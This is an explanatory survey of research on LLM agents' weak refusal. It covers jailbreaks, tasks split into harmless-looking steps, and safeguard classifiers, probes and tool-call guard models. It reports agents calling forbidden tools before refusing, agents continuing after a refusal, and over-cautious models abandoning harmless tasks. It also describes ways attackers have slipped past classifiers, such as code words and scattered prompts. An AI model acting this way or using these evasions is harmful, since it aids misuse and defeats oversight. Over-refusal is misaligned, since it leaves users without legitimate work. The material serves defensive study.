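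Choosing one action at a time could weaken refusal because each choice is small, such as which button to press. Requiring the model to call a tool, as some providers let developers do, could also weaken refusal by making it harder for the model to answer with one. This option alone raised Claude 3 Haiku's harm score on AgentHarm from 11.1% to 33.9%, and GPT-4o's from 48.4% to 57.7%.

Input length alone does not seem to explain why agents comply more. When Kumar and colleagues put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens in front of the chat requests, only Gemini 1.5 complied more often. Unlike an irrelevant web page, an agent's input includes its own earlier actions. Once those actions show the agent working on a task, it may be more likely to continue, much as chatbots do in gradual escalation attacks. This would fit the drop from 22 refusals to 16 when Chiang and colleagues added the web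 pages and action history, but they added both together and could not tell which mattered.

### When a refusal does not stop the run

In chat, when a model writes "I can't help with that", nothing else happens unless the user replies. In an agent, the harness controls what happens next, and if it does not treat a refusal as the end of the run, it prompts the model for its next action. Kumar and colleagues found runs in which the browser agent apologised, repeated the apology and then began the task anyway.

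Each step gives the model another chance to comply, much as retrying a request does for an attacker. If a model refused each step independently 95% of the time, it would take at least one harmful action within 10 steps about 40% of the time. But one action rarely completes a task, and longer runs also give the model more chances to start refusing. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that jailbroken models often begin to comply and then recover, which matters more for an agent that needs several correct steps than for a chatbot that has already revealed the answer.

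What newer models write still doesn't always match what they do. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with jailbreaks in settings such as finance, medicine and law. All six sometimes called a forbidden tool and then refused in their final message. Even when the system prompt told the model to check whether each action was authorised, this happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs (roughly 5%).

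Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound, because a run counted as a mismatch if the agent called a forbidden tool but its final message contained a refusal and no personal data. An agent that opened a patient's record and then refused to share it would count, for example. A refusal at that point can still prevent most of the harm if the tool only reads data, but it comes too late if the tool has already sent a payment or deleted a file.

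### Harm that only appears across steps

Some tasks only look harmful after several steps, so a model could comply with them even if it refused every openly harmful request in every format. A malicious user can create such a task by splitting up a harmful one. *AgentHazard* (2026), a test set for agents that use computers, has 2,653 cases that each pair a harmful goal with steps that look legitimate individually.

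Agents can also fail this way without an attacker. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) presents 600 office tasks in which the user means well and no single screen looks dangerous. In one, the agent has to book a spa session for a client who, according to her record, is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Another page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C. Failures on these tasks are not jailbreaks, but the tasks are a good test of whether an agent can put two facts together before it acts, which it would also need to do to notice an attack split into parts.

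Zhou and colleagues compared versions of each task that differed in a single place. Models including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs when they had to work out the danger from the screens, but in 1.1% to 22.0% when the user stated the danger in one extra sentence. The models opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99.3% of runs, and they recognised the problem when Zhou and colleagues asked about the same pages directly.

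So the models often had the relevant facts and could judge them, but did not use that judgement when choosing what to do. Part of this failure is not specific to safety. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with budget limits, the agents tended to overlook those too, somewhat more often. Better general attention to the task might therefore help as much as more refusal training.

The setup of the agent may also matter. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports results for complete agent frameworks, which wrap a model in additional software. They generally went ahead without an explicit refusal in at least one of three runs on about 95% of tasks or more, however much safety training the underlying model had. This figure doesn't measure whether the agents completed the harm, and counting the worst of three runs makes it higher. Still, it suggests that developers cannot expect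 a cautious model to stay cautious in every framework.

### How developers train against the gap

The most direct remedy is to train refusal on agent runs as well as chats. Developers collect or generate runs with harmful goals, mark where the agent should have stopped, and train the model to refuse at that point, given everything that came before. They also need similar but harmless runs in which the right response is to continue. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse whenever it sees a certain tool, just as chat models learned to refuse questions containing the word "shoot".

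This training should help with unfamiliar formats, such as long page descriptions or lists of past actions. It can also teach a model to stop partway through a task, which examples of refusing an opening request do not. However, as Kumar and colleagues point out, a developer can hardly foresee every use of an agent before releasing a model, and each new kind of tool may bring back part of the gap.

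No amount of training data can teach a model to distinguish an honest user from a malicious one if everything it has seen so far is identical in both cases. The model will have the same probability of refusing each user, so any change that makes it more likely to refuse the malicious user makes it equally more likely to refuse the honest one. In the IT-support example, suppose 100 employees ask for a list of administrator accounts and one of them is planning a theft. If all 100 tickets look the same to the agent, it can stop the thief for certain only by refusing all 100 requests.

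Training on whole trajectories helps when the earlier steps contain a clue. If the same employee has just asked how to switch off the security log, *h* is different, so the model can learn to respond differently. This training cannot help when the clue is in another session, or when the two users differ only in whether a claim of authorisation is true.

#### Reasoning about written policies

Developers can also give the model a written safety policy during training and reward it for reasoning about the policy before it answers. They hope a rule such as "do not help anyone access another person's account" will carry over to new formats better than a collection of examples, because the model works out what fulfilling a request would involve. Cartagena and Teixeira cite earlier work by Guan and colleagues in which explicit reasoning about safety improved refusal.

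The evidence from agents is mixed, and it mostly comes from telling already trained models to reason. On AgentHarm, telling GPT-4o to reason before each action lowered its harm score from 48.4% to 32.8%. With the jailbreak template added, the instruction made no difference, and the score was 72.6%. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the open-weight and flagship models took the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of runs without reasoning and in 17.5% to 51.9% with it.

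That is a large improvement, but in 81% to 87% of the harmful runs by one version of DeepSeek's model, the model wrote down the conflict and then confirmed the booking anyway. The share was 50% to 69% for the other reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues checked. Training therefore has to reward a model for acting on its conclusion as well as for reasoning well. Reasoning also cannot supply missing facts, so a model may follow the policy perfectly and still approve a step that only looks permitted.

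#### Ranking instructions by source

A third kind of training makes the model more likely to put the developer's instructions above the user's and to give no authority to text in a web page or file. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources, and the correct response follows the higher-ranking one.

Ranking instructions is aimed mainly at prompt injection, but it also helps against a malicious user if the company has written a relevant rule. In an experiment on AgentHarm, Andriushchenko and colleagues added a short instruction to the system prompt telling the model to refuse malicious requests and to put this above anything that followed. With the jailbreak template, GPT-4o's harm score fell from 72.7% to 9.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.7% to 29.4%, but Mistral Large 2's fell only from 80.5% to 79.5%. They had tuned the template without this instruction, so an attacker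 who knew about the instruction might do better.

Cartagena and Teixeira found that the system prompt still has a large effect on newer models. They compared a neutral prompt, one that stressed authorisation, and one that encouraged tool use. Across these prompts, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive. A company that tells its agent to be proactive with tools may unintentionally undo some of the model's safety training.

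Ranking instructions by source does not help when the user is entitled to make the request and no higher rule forbids it, as is the case when each step looks legitimate. It may even do harm, because a model trained to distrust what it reads on a web page could ignore facts there when it should ignore only orders. Zhou and colleagues found that the same warning stopped agents far more often when it came from the user than when it appeared on a screen, but their experiment does not show whether this kind of training caused the difference.

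### How far has the gap closed?

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) provides the clearest comparison over time. Yildirim ran 176 AgentHarm tasks on newer models, with and without a jailbreak prompt similar to the one from 2024. The table compares some of these results with the original ones.

| Model | Tested by | Harm score, asked plainly | Harm score with jailbreak |
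|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 13.5% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 15.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Yildirim | 10.1% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yildirim | 10.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yildirim | 23.3% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yildirim | 51.8% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | Yildirim | 38.9% | 85.3% |

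OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have improved a great deal, especially against the jailbreak. Google's results are uneven. Without the jailbreak, Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro. DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7% of the harmful tasks without the jailbreak and none with it. Yildirim used a smaller set of tasks than Andriushchenko and colleagues, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

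The jailbreak column probably makes the newer models look safer than they are, because the prompt had been public for well over a year and developers had time to train against it. An adaptive attack would be a harder test. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the jailbreak prompt raised refusals from 88.6% to 94.9%, perhaps because the model had learned to recognise prompts of this kind.

Yildirim did not run a chat version, so these figures limit how large the gap can be but do not measure it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a harm score of 5.5% when asked plainly. Because a chat score cannot be below zero, a comparable chat test could have found a gap of at most 5.5 points on these tasks. The gap could still be large for DeepSeek 3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

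Refusal in these agents is also sensitive to irrelevant details about the user. Yildirim added a few sentences in which the user mentioned an ordinary office job and some hobbies. Harm scores generally fell, but so did scores on the harmless tasks, from 59.5% to 50.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 62.3% to 55.7% for GPT-5.2. Part of the drop in harm scores therefore seems to come from a general reluctance to carry out tasks, including harmless ones.

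Results are less reassuring in longer interactions. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations averaging 14.7 turns, with a simulated attacker that adapted to each reply. In one example, a user asks for a summary of an internal sales report, then for individual customers' records, and finally for the data to be sent to someone outside the company, claiming that a manager has approved it. GPT-5.6 Sol took a prohibited action in 2% of runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 4% and Mistral Large 3 in 58%. Some failures came only after several safe steps.

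Claude Haiku 4.5, which had done well on AgentHarm, failed in 41% of these runs. A model that recognises openly malicious tasks can evidently still miss when a legitimate task has turned into something else. Asif and colleagues call their results preliminary, and some are odd. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, failed in only 7% of runs, a lower rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The tests also include attacks through files and other material that the agent reads, so they measure more than jailbreaks by users.

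The newest models in these studies nearly solve even the harder problem of harm across screens, but often by doing less overall. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs. But three of the five configurations finished only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless versions, compared with more than 90% for the less cautious general-purpose models. Claude Opus 5 stopped on about a quarter to a third of the harmless tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol at high reasoning effort usually ran out of steps before finishing. At low effort, GPT-6.1 Sol took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs and still completed 83.6% of the harmless tasks, the best combination of safety and usefulness in the tests.

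## How do classifiers screen what goes into and out of an agent?

Making a model more cautious often makes it less useful, as with the agents that left harmless tasks unfinished. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and add a classifier that screens the text going in and out. The developer can focus the classifier on a few dangerous subjects and retrain it when a new attack appears.

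Anthropic has documented its version, Constitutional Classifiers, in unusual detail. It built them to stop Claude from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the published tests measure written answers and provide little direct evidence about harmful actions. Anthropic now runs similar classifiers on its Fable models, which work as agents, and these classifiers also cover cyberattacks.

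### Training from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and prohibited content. The list for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry but prohibits acquiring restricted chemicals. If the list left out allowed content, the classifier might learn to treat all chemistry as suspect.

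The researchers turn the list into a classifier in four steps.

1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks. An attacker model invents more attacks, including long ones and ones that take several turns.
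3. The researchers add ordinary harmless text to reduce false positives.
4. They fine-tune two language models on the results, one to judge inputs and the other to judge outputs.

After each token of an answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The user will still have seen any text displayed before the stop. The input classifier also blocks attempts to set up a code between user and model, because the output classifier could not decode the answer.

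Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer ten prohibited questions. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

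The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers trained a smaller and more precise version. With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attackers in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

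Written rules also let a developer later change what a classifier blocks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifier blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the constitution with expert advice, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, although the classifier still blocks dual-use work such as virology and drug design.

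### Reading the request and the answer together

Attackers got around the first version by exploiting the separation between its two classifiers. For example, they could ask the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, and the answer would look harmless to a classifier that processed it without the request. They could also scatter pieces of a prohibited question through computer code and have the model reassemble them.

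Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which judges each answer in the context of the conversation. Attackers found serious weaknesses less than half as often, but the new classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced.

To bring the cost down, the researchers put a cheap detector in front. It screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. An earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives the cost of such a system as

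C = C₁ + *f* · C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running the cheap and expensive stages on everything, and *f* is the fraction of harmless traffic that the cheap stage passes on. In the final 2026 system, the cheap stage passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the expensive classifier cost roughly a eighteenth of what it would cost to run on everything.

The lightweight detector can raise many false alarms without much harm, because each one only leads to a closer look. Misses are more serious, because if an attacker can make the detector confidently rate an exchange as harmless, the better classifier never checks it, as the earlier study warned.

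### Probes inside the model

The cheap stage in the final system is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text so far. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*.

Here *h*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A higher score *z*ₜ means harm is more likely. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no work. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

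A single word, such as the name of a poison in a detective story, can make the score jump, so the researchers smooth the scores. In training they average over 16 tokens at a time, and in use they keep a running average, which requires storing only one number. A harmful answer should keep the average high for longer than a stray word would.

Training has a second difficulty, because the label covers the whole exchange but the probe must judge it partway through. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, and one of them goes on to give prohibited instructions. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to rate the shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers instead weight the error at each token by

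*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ),

where *z̄*ₜ is the smoothed score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores.

For an exchange with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three points, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. If the exchange is harmful, the probe's low scores on the harmless opening add almost nothing to the penalty. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all the correction applies to the false alarm at the third point. This weighting suits a system in which one high score is enough to stop an answer.

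Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it further. The best probe, which read every layer of the model, let through about 1.4% of attacks from a fixed collection. It nearly matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged harmless science questions more often.

The two together did better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The scores that the probe and the classifier gave to attacks were less alike than the scores of two separate classifiers. For exchanges that the probe escalates, the final system combines the scores:

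*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier).

Suppose the system blocks anything with a combined score above zero. A disguised request that scores −1 with the classifier but 3 with the probe has a combined score of 1.2, so the system blocks it. A chemistry lesson that scores 1 with the probe but −4 with the classifier has a combined score of −1.25, so the system allows it.

Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can control the model's input much more easily than its internal activations. That is plausible, but the earlier study raised the possibility that a probe could be more vulnerable to direct attack because it is part of the model being attacked. Attackers have since tested the complete system thoroughly, but those tests do not show how well the probe would work alone.

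### Cost, refusals and attacks

The January 2026 preprint of *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs. It records a high-risk vulnerability when an attack gets answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost of the classifiers, relative to the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
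|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final design is much cheaper. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

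The security improvement over the two middle designs is much less certain. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final design, for rewards of up to $35,000, and found one high-risk vulnerability. A second would have raised the final design's rate to 0.0101 per 1,000 attempts, which is worse than either middle design's. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions, which is good evidence that such attacks are now hard to find by hand.

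The final design's refusal rate is very low, at 0.05%, or about one exchange in 2,000. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but it is only about a one-third drop from the 0.073% rate of the researchers' own version of the old design. The final design also refused slightly more than the two middle ones.

### Why most flags are false

Even so, most of the exchanges such a classifier flags are probably harmless. If a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 0.05% of the rest will flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones.

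- Correct flags: 0.95 × 100 = 95.
- False flags: 0.0005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 5,000.
- Share of flags that are correct: 95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%.

The number of harmful exchanges is a guess, while the other two rates are close to figures that Anthropic has reported for different versions of its system. Catching every harmful exchange would raise the share of correct flags to only 2.0%, and halving the false positive rate would raise it to 3.7%. The share depends most on how rare harmful exchanges are. If there were 10,000 instead of 100, about two thirds of the flags would be correct.

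Automatic blocking can still make sense when only 1.9% of blocked exchanges are harmful, depending on how severe the harm is. Blocking about 53 harmless exchanges for each harmful one is not worth it to prevent a rude email, but it is acceptable if the harmful exchange would have helped someone make a biological weapon.

False positives are a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots, because a single task can involve hundreds of exchanges between the model and its tools. If each of 200 exchanges had an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, about 10% of harmless tasks would be flagged at least once. In practice, flags cluster, so most tasks would run without interruption while some, such as a security audit, would stop repeatedly.

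Human review is harder to justify on these numbers. Reviewing the 5,095 flags at ten minutes each would take about 850 hours, or roughly a month's work for five people, to find 95 harmful exchanges. Suspending an account after one flag would be wrong about 98% of the time. Repeated flags are better evidence, but a toxicologist doing ordinary work would also be flagged repeatedly.

### Falling back to a weaker model

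A third response is to pass the flagged request to a less capable model, so that an honest user still gets an answer and a malicious one gets less help. Flagging a harmless request by mistake then does less harm, so the developer can tolerate more of these mistakes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless.

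According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, blocked biology requests go to Claude Opus 5, and blocked requests for offensive cybersecurity techniques go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback. To make coordinated attacks on the classifiers more expensive, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, but only in the categories where false positives are rarest.

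The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. This lets them catch attacks hidden in that content, but a web page can also trigger a block when the user has asked for nothing unusual. In principle, an outsider could plant alarming text on a page to interrupt the agents that visit it.

Developers who build agents on Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback to a weaker model themselves. Otherwise the model stops and returns a reason, perhaps halfway through a task. Even with a fallback, the weaker model may handle the remaining steps badly, so developers need to know when a switch has happened. Anthropic at first hid the switch for requests about building advanced AI models, but made it visible after researchers complained (Fortune, 2026).

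### Open and rival designs

A company that runs an open model has to supply its own classifiers. Llama Guard, which Meta first released in 2023, is a language model that labels messages and answers as safe or unsafe based on a list of hazards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, takes the text and a policy written by the developer, and reasons about the policy before classifying the text. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, while Constitutional Classifiers have to be retrained. However, the reasoning makes each check slower and more expensive.

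Meta designed LlamaFirewall specifically for agents. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, it has three parts. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that screens incoming text, AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to watch for departures from the user's goal, and CodeShield applies fixed rules to find security flaws in code the agent writes.

In 2026, OpenAI gave two of its GPT-5.6 models classifiers that read their activations. According to the security company NeuralTrust, these classifiers pause the answer while a separate check decides whether to continue. A fast classifier also checks every conversation for sensitive topics, and a slower reasoning model examines what it finds.

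| Design | What it reads | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | A user's message or a model's answer | Before the model reads the message, or before the answer leaves |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Any text, plus a written policy | Wherever the developer adds the check |
| PromptGuard 2 | Text from users and tools | Before the model reads it |
| AlignmentCheck | Reasoning, tool calls and output, compared with the user's goal | During the run |
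| CodeShield | Code that the agent writes | Before the code reaches the user |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Activations, then the conversation | While the model writes |
| GPT-5.6 activation classifiers | Activations | While the model writes |

Classifiers that read activations need access to the model's internals. A company that rents a closed model can therefore add only classifiers that read text, and has to rely on the provider for any that read activations.

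LlamaFirewall reduced successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.7% on AgentDojo, a test environment for agents. That result says more about outsiders who hijack an agent than about users who misuse one. AlignmentCheck stops an agent that drifts from what its user asked for, and an agent that is helping a malicious user is doing exactly what its user asked for. (Models that judge individual tool calls can apply other rules too.)

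Its false positive rates would also be a problem at scale. PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks in Meta's own test data with a 1% false positive rate, and AlignmentCheck caught 83% with a 2.5% false positive rate. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, a 1% rate would produce about 100,000 false flags, and only one flag in a thousand would be correct. These rates are only roughly comparable to Anthropic's 0.05%, because the companies measured them on different data. A small company with a narrow workflow may be able to tolerate 1%, especially if a flag only triggers another check.

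OpenAI's main published figure is its claim that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Some of that increase must be harmless activity, since OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards hinder honest users and lets them retry on a less capable model. The figure does not show how much of the increase is harmless.

Google also uses probes in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested them on requests related to cyberattacks. Pairing a probe with a prompted classifier (a language model that follows written instructions for judging text) gave the best accuracy and used little compute. This agrees with Anthropic's result on a different model and subject. Google also found that existing probes became unreliable when inputs went from short to long, which is a serious weakness for agents.

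### Harm spread over a long run

A probe that averages its scores over a long input can miss a short harmful passage. Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 0.9 in a 100,000-token input, and everything else scores 0.01. The average rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0104. Taking the highest value of a running average, as Cunningham and colleagues did in their earlier study, avoids this dilution, but a longer text gives harmless passages more chances to score highly. Google's researchers designed new kinds of probe for long inputs and found that the probes also needed varied training data.

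A better probe would not help if no single passage is harmful, as when an employee splits the theft of a colleague's files across several IT-support tickets. An exchange classifier can compare a request with its answer and earlier turns in the conversation, but it cannot connect tickets it reads separately.

A classifier that reads one request at a time loses the evidence that builds up across requests. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning a theft, and a thief is three times as likely as an honest user to make each of ten requests. After one request, the chance that the user is a thief is about 0.003%. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, all ten multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which raises the chance to roughly 37%. The classifier that reads them singly can catch this thief only by also flagging a large share of honest requests.

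OpenAI has started to combine evidence in this way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes test conversations about violence and self-harm in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. It also describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company gives its monitoring systems more context for users it considers high-risk and trains the model to refuse more of their requests.

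Concentrating on high-risk users also eases the base-rate problem. If one in 100 of these users' exchanges were harmful, about 95% of the flags from a classifier with the same 95% detection rate and 0.05% false-positive rate would be correct. The false-positive rate might be higher in this group, however, because it would also have a larger share of people whose legitimate work looks suspicious. OpenAI warns that its systems may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

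## How can each action be checked before it runs?

An agent can do harm well before it writes the final answer that an output classifier screens. Mia and colleagues used a self-check called Self-Eval to defend their agent against the task-splitting planning attack. It cut harmful final answers to 0%, but 94% of the plans were still unsafe.

Developers can check each tool call after the model proposes it and before the harness runs it. Some use a guard model trained to give a verdict directly. Others use a guard agent, which retrieves or writes rules and then tests the call against them.

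### Safe answers from unsafe plans

Mia and colleagues built an agent with tools, a memory and a replaceable defence, and kept everything except the defence the same throughout. They used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to choose the tools and Llama-3.1-8B to write the final answers. They took the requests from AgentHarm and used GPT-5-mini to judge the results.

| Setup | Plans judged unsafe | Final answers judged harmful | Delay |
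|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 26% | 13% | 32 s |
| Planning attack | 91% | 12% | 122 s |
| Attack, with a reminder to be safe | 89% | 12% | 122 s |
| Attack, with examples of safe behaviour | 93% | 15% | 133 s |
| Attack, with repeated checks of shortened prompts | 90% | 2% | 130 s |
| Attack, with Self-Eval | 94% | 0% | 503 s |

The experiment is small. The percentages of harmful answers are consistent with a set of 52 requests, which would mean Self-Eval removed six harmful answers. Zero harmful answers in 52 is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. The difference between 91% and 94% of plans being unsafe is probably a single plan.

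The result was also partly predictable, because these defences mainly protect the model's answer and there was little reason to expect them to repair the plan. An unsafe plan also doesn't always lead to an unsafe action. Under attack, the agent made only 74 tool calls, fewer than 1.5 per request, and the judge marked 68% of tool use unsafe, compared with 75% without the attack. The experiment shows that a harmless answer is poor evidence of a harmless plan, but not that the attack caused more harmful actions.

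Two other attacks had similar results. An automated search for jailbreak prompts raised the rate of harmful answers from 13% to 25%. Self-Eval cut the rate to 0%, but 26% of plans were still unsafe. The other attack planted material in the agent's memory. Self-Eval again stopped every harmful answer, but 96% of the stored memory was still unsafe.

The defences also had drawbacks. Self-Eval added less than a second to ordinary prompts but roughly quadrupled the delay under the planning attack. On 250 harmless prompts, it raised the refusal rate from 2.4% to 4.4% when Qwen3.5-4B wrote the answers, but lowered it from 8.0% to 5.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. The method that checks shortened versions of the prompt refused 2.8% of harmless prompts with Qwen and 46.8% with Llama. Developers therefore can't assume that a defence tuned on one model will suit another.

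Paraphrasing each prompt before the model answers it was the most effective defence that did not simply refuse everything. It cut the average success rate of nine chatbot jailbreaks on Llama from 34% to 0.7%, but quadrupled the refusal rate for harmless prompts to 33%. Self-Eval let 18% of those jailbreaks through, so it is not a reliable filter even for answers.

### How a guard model judges a tool call

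Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, describe the task of a guard model as

*y*ₜ = *f*(*a*ₜ, *H*ₜ, *u*, *T*),

where *a*ₜ is the tool call that the agent proposes at step *t*, *H*ₜ is the history of earlier calls and results, *u* is the user's request and *T* is the list of available tools. The verdict *y*ₜ has to arrive before the call runs. Their guard model, TS-Guard, has 7 billion parameters and works as follows.

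1. The harness holds the proposed call and sends it to TS-Guard with the request, the history and the tool descriptions.
2. TS-Guard writes a short analysis of the run so far.
3. It judges whether the user's request is harmful.
4. It judges whether the proposed call is connected to an attack hidden in something the agent has read.
5. It rates the call as safe, controversial or unsafe.

Suppose the IT-support agent, while fixing the sales report, proposes emailing a password file to an outside address. If the instruction came from text in the error log, step 4 should expose it. If the employee asked for it in the ticket, nothing in the log will look suspicious, so the guard has to recognise the problem at step 3.

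Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard by reinforcement learning on 2,193 labelled steps from agent runs, with the reward

*r* = 1 − (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃)/3.

Each *e* corresponds to one of the three judgments and is 1 if the guard gets that judgment wrong and 0 if right. A guard that rates a call correctly but misjudges the request therefore loses a third of the reward. Training on all three judgments produced fewer false positives than training on the final rating alone.

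TS-Guard classified 92% of steps correctly on runs from AgentDojo, where outsiders hide instructions in what the agent reads, and 85% on runs from AgentHarm, where the user is malicious. GPT-4o, given the same guard instructions, classified 56% and 75% correctly.

Despite these accuracy figures, TS-Guard's false positive rate differs greatly between the two sets. The number of safe and unsafe steps in each set implies that it wrongly flagged about 64 of 868 safe steps from AgentDojo (7%) and about 95 of 206 from AgentHarm (46%). AgentHarm's harmless tasks closely resemble its harmful ones, so 46% is probably far above the rate in an ordinary office. Still, it suggests that TS-Guard relies heavily on the subject of a request when the user may be the attacker.

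Both rates count calls rated "controversial" as flagged. If the harness blocked only calls rated "unsafe", TS-Guard would catch 53% of the unsafe steps from AgentDojo instead of 89%. The operator's decision whether to block "controversial" calls therefore matters about as much as the choice of guard model.

### Training data that isolates the decision

Real agent runs contain few unsafe steps, and a guard trained on them can learn the wrong rule. If every example with a payment tool is a theft, the guard may learn to block all payments. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates training runs in related groups to prevent this.

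A language model first plans a run with exactly one unsafe step, and a simulator plays it out. The researchers then keep everything before that step and generate two safe continuations, one where the agent refuses to go on and one where it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. They also generate a separate, harmless run that uses the same tools. Because the safe and unsafe versions share a history, the guard has to base its verdict on the proposed action.

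The harmless runs raised the guard's F1 score on AgentHarm steps from 69.2 to 75.2. F1 combines the share of unsafe steps the guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

The resulting guard model, StepGuard, has 4 billion parameters. After a first stage of training on 3,000 examples, it was too cautious, classifying 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on another 4,000 examples and gave more weight to whichever class the guard was doing worse on. Leaving out some adjustments and limits, the weights are

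*w*(safe) = 1 + λ · max(−Δ, 0) and *w*(unsafe) = 1 + λ · max(Δ, 0),

where Δ is the accuracy on safe examples minus the accuracy on unsafe ones, and λ sets the strength of the correction. With Δ = −0.218 and λ = 2, for instance, a safe example would count 1.44 times as much as an unsafe one. As the gap closes, the weights return to 1.

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy on safe examples from 75.3% to 78.4% and lowered it on unsafe ones from 88.3% to 86.4%. Agents using the balanced guard completed 5.4 percentage points more harmless tasks on AgentDojo than those using the ordinary version, and 6.7 points more on AgentDyn, another prompt-injection test. Attack success rose by only 0.3 points on each.

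### What a 77.3% cut in attacks covers

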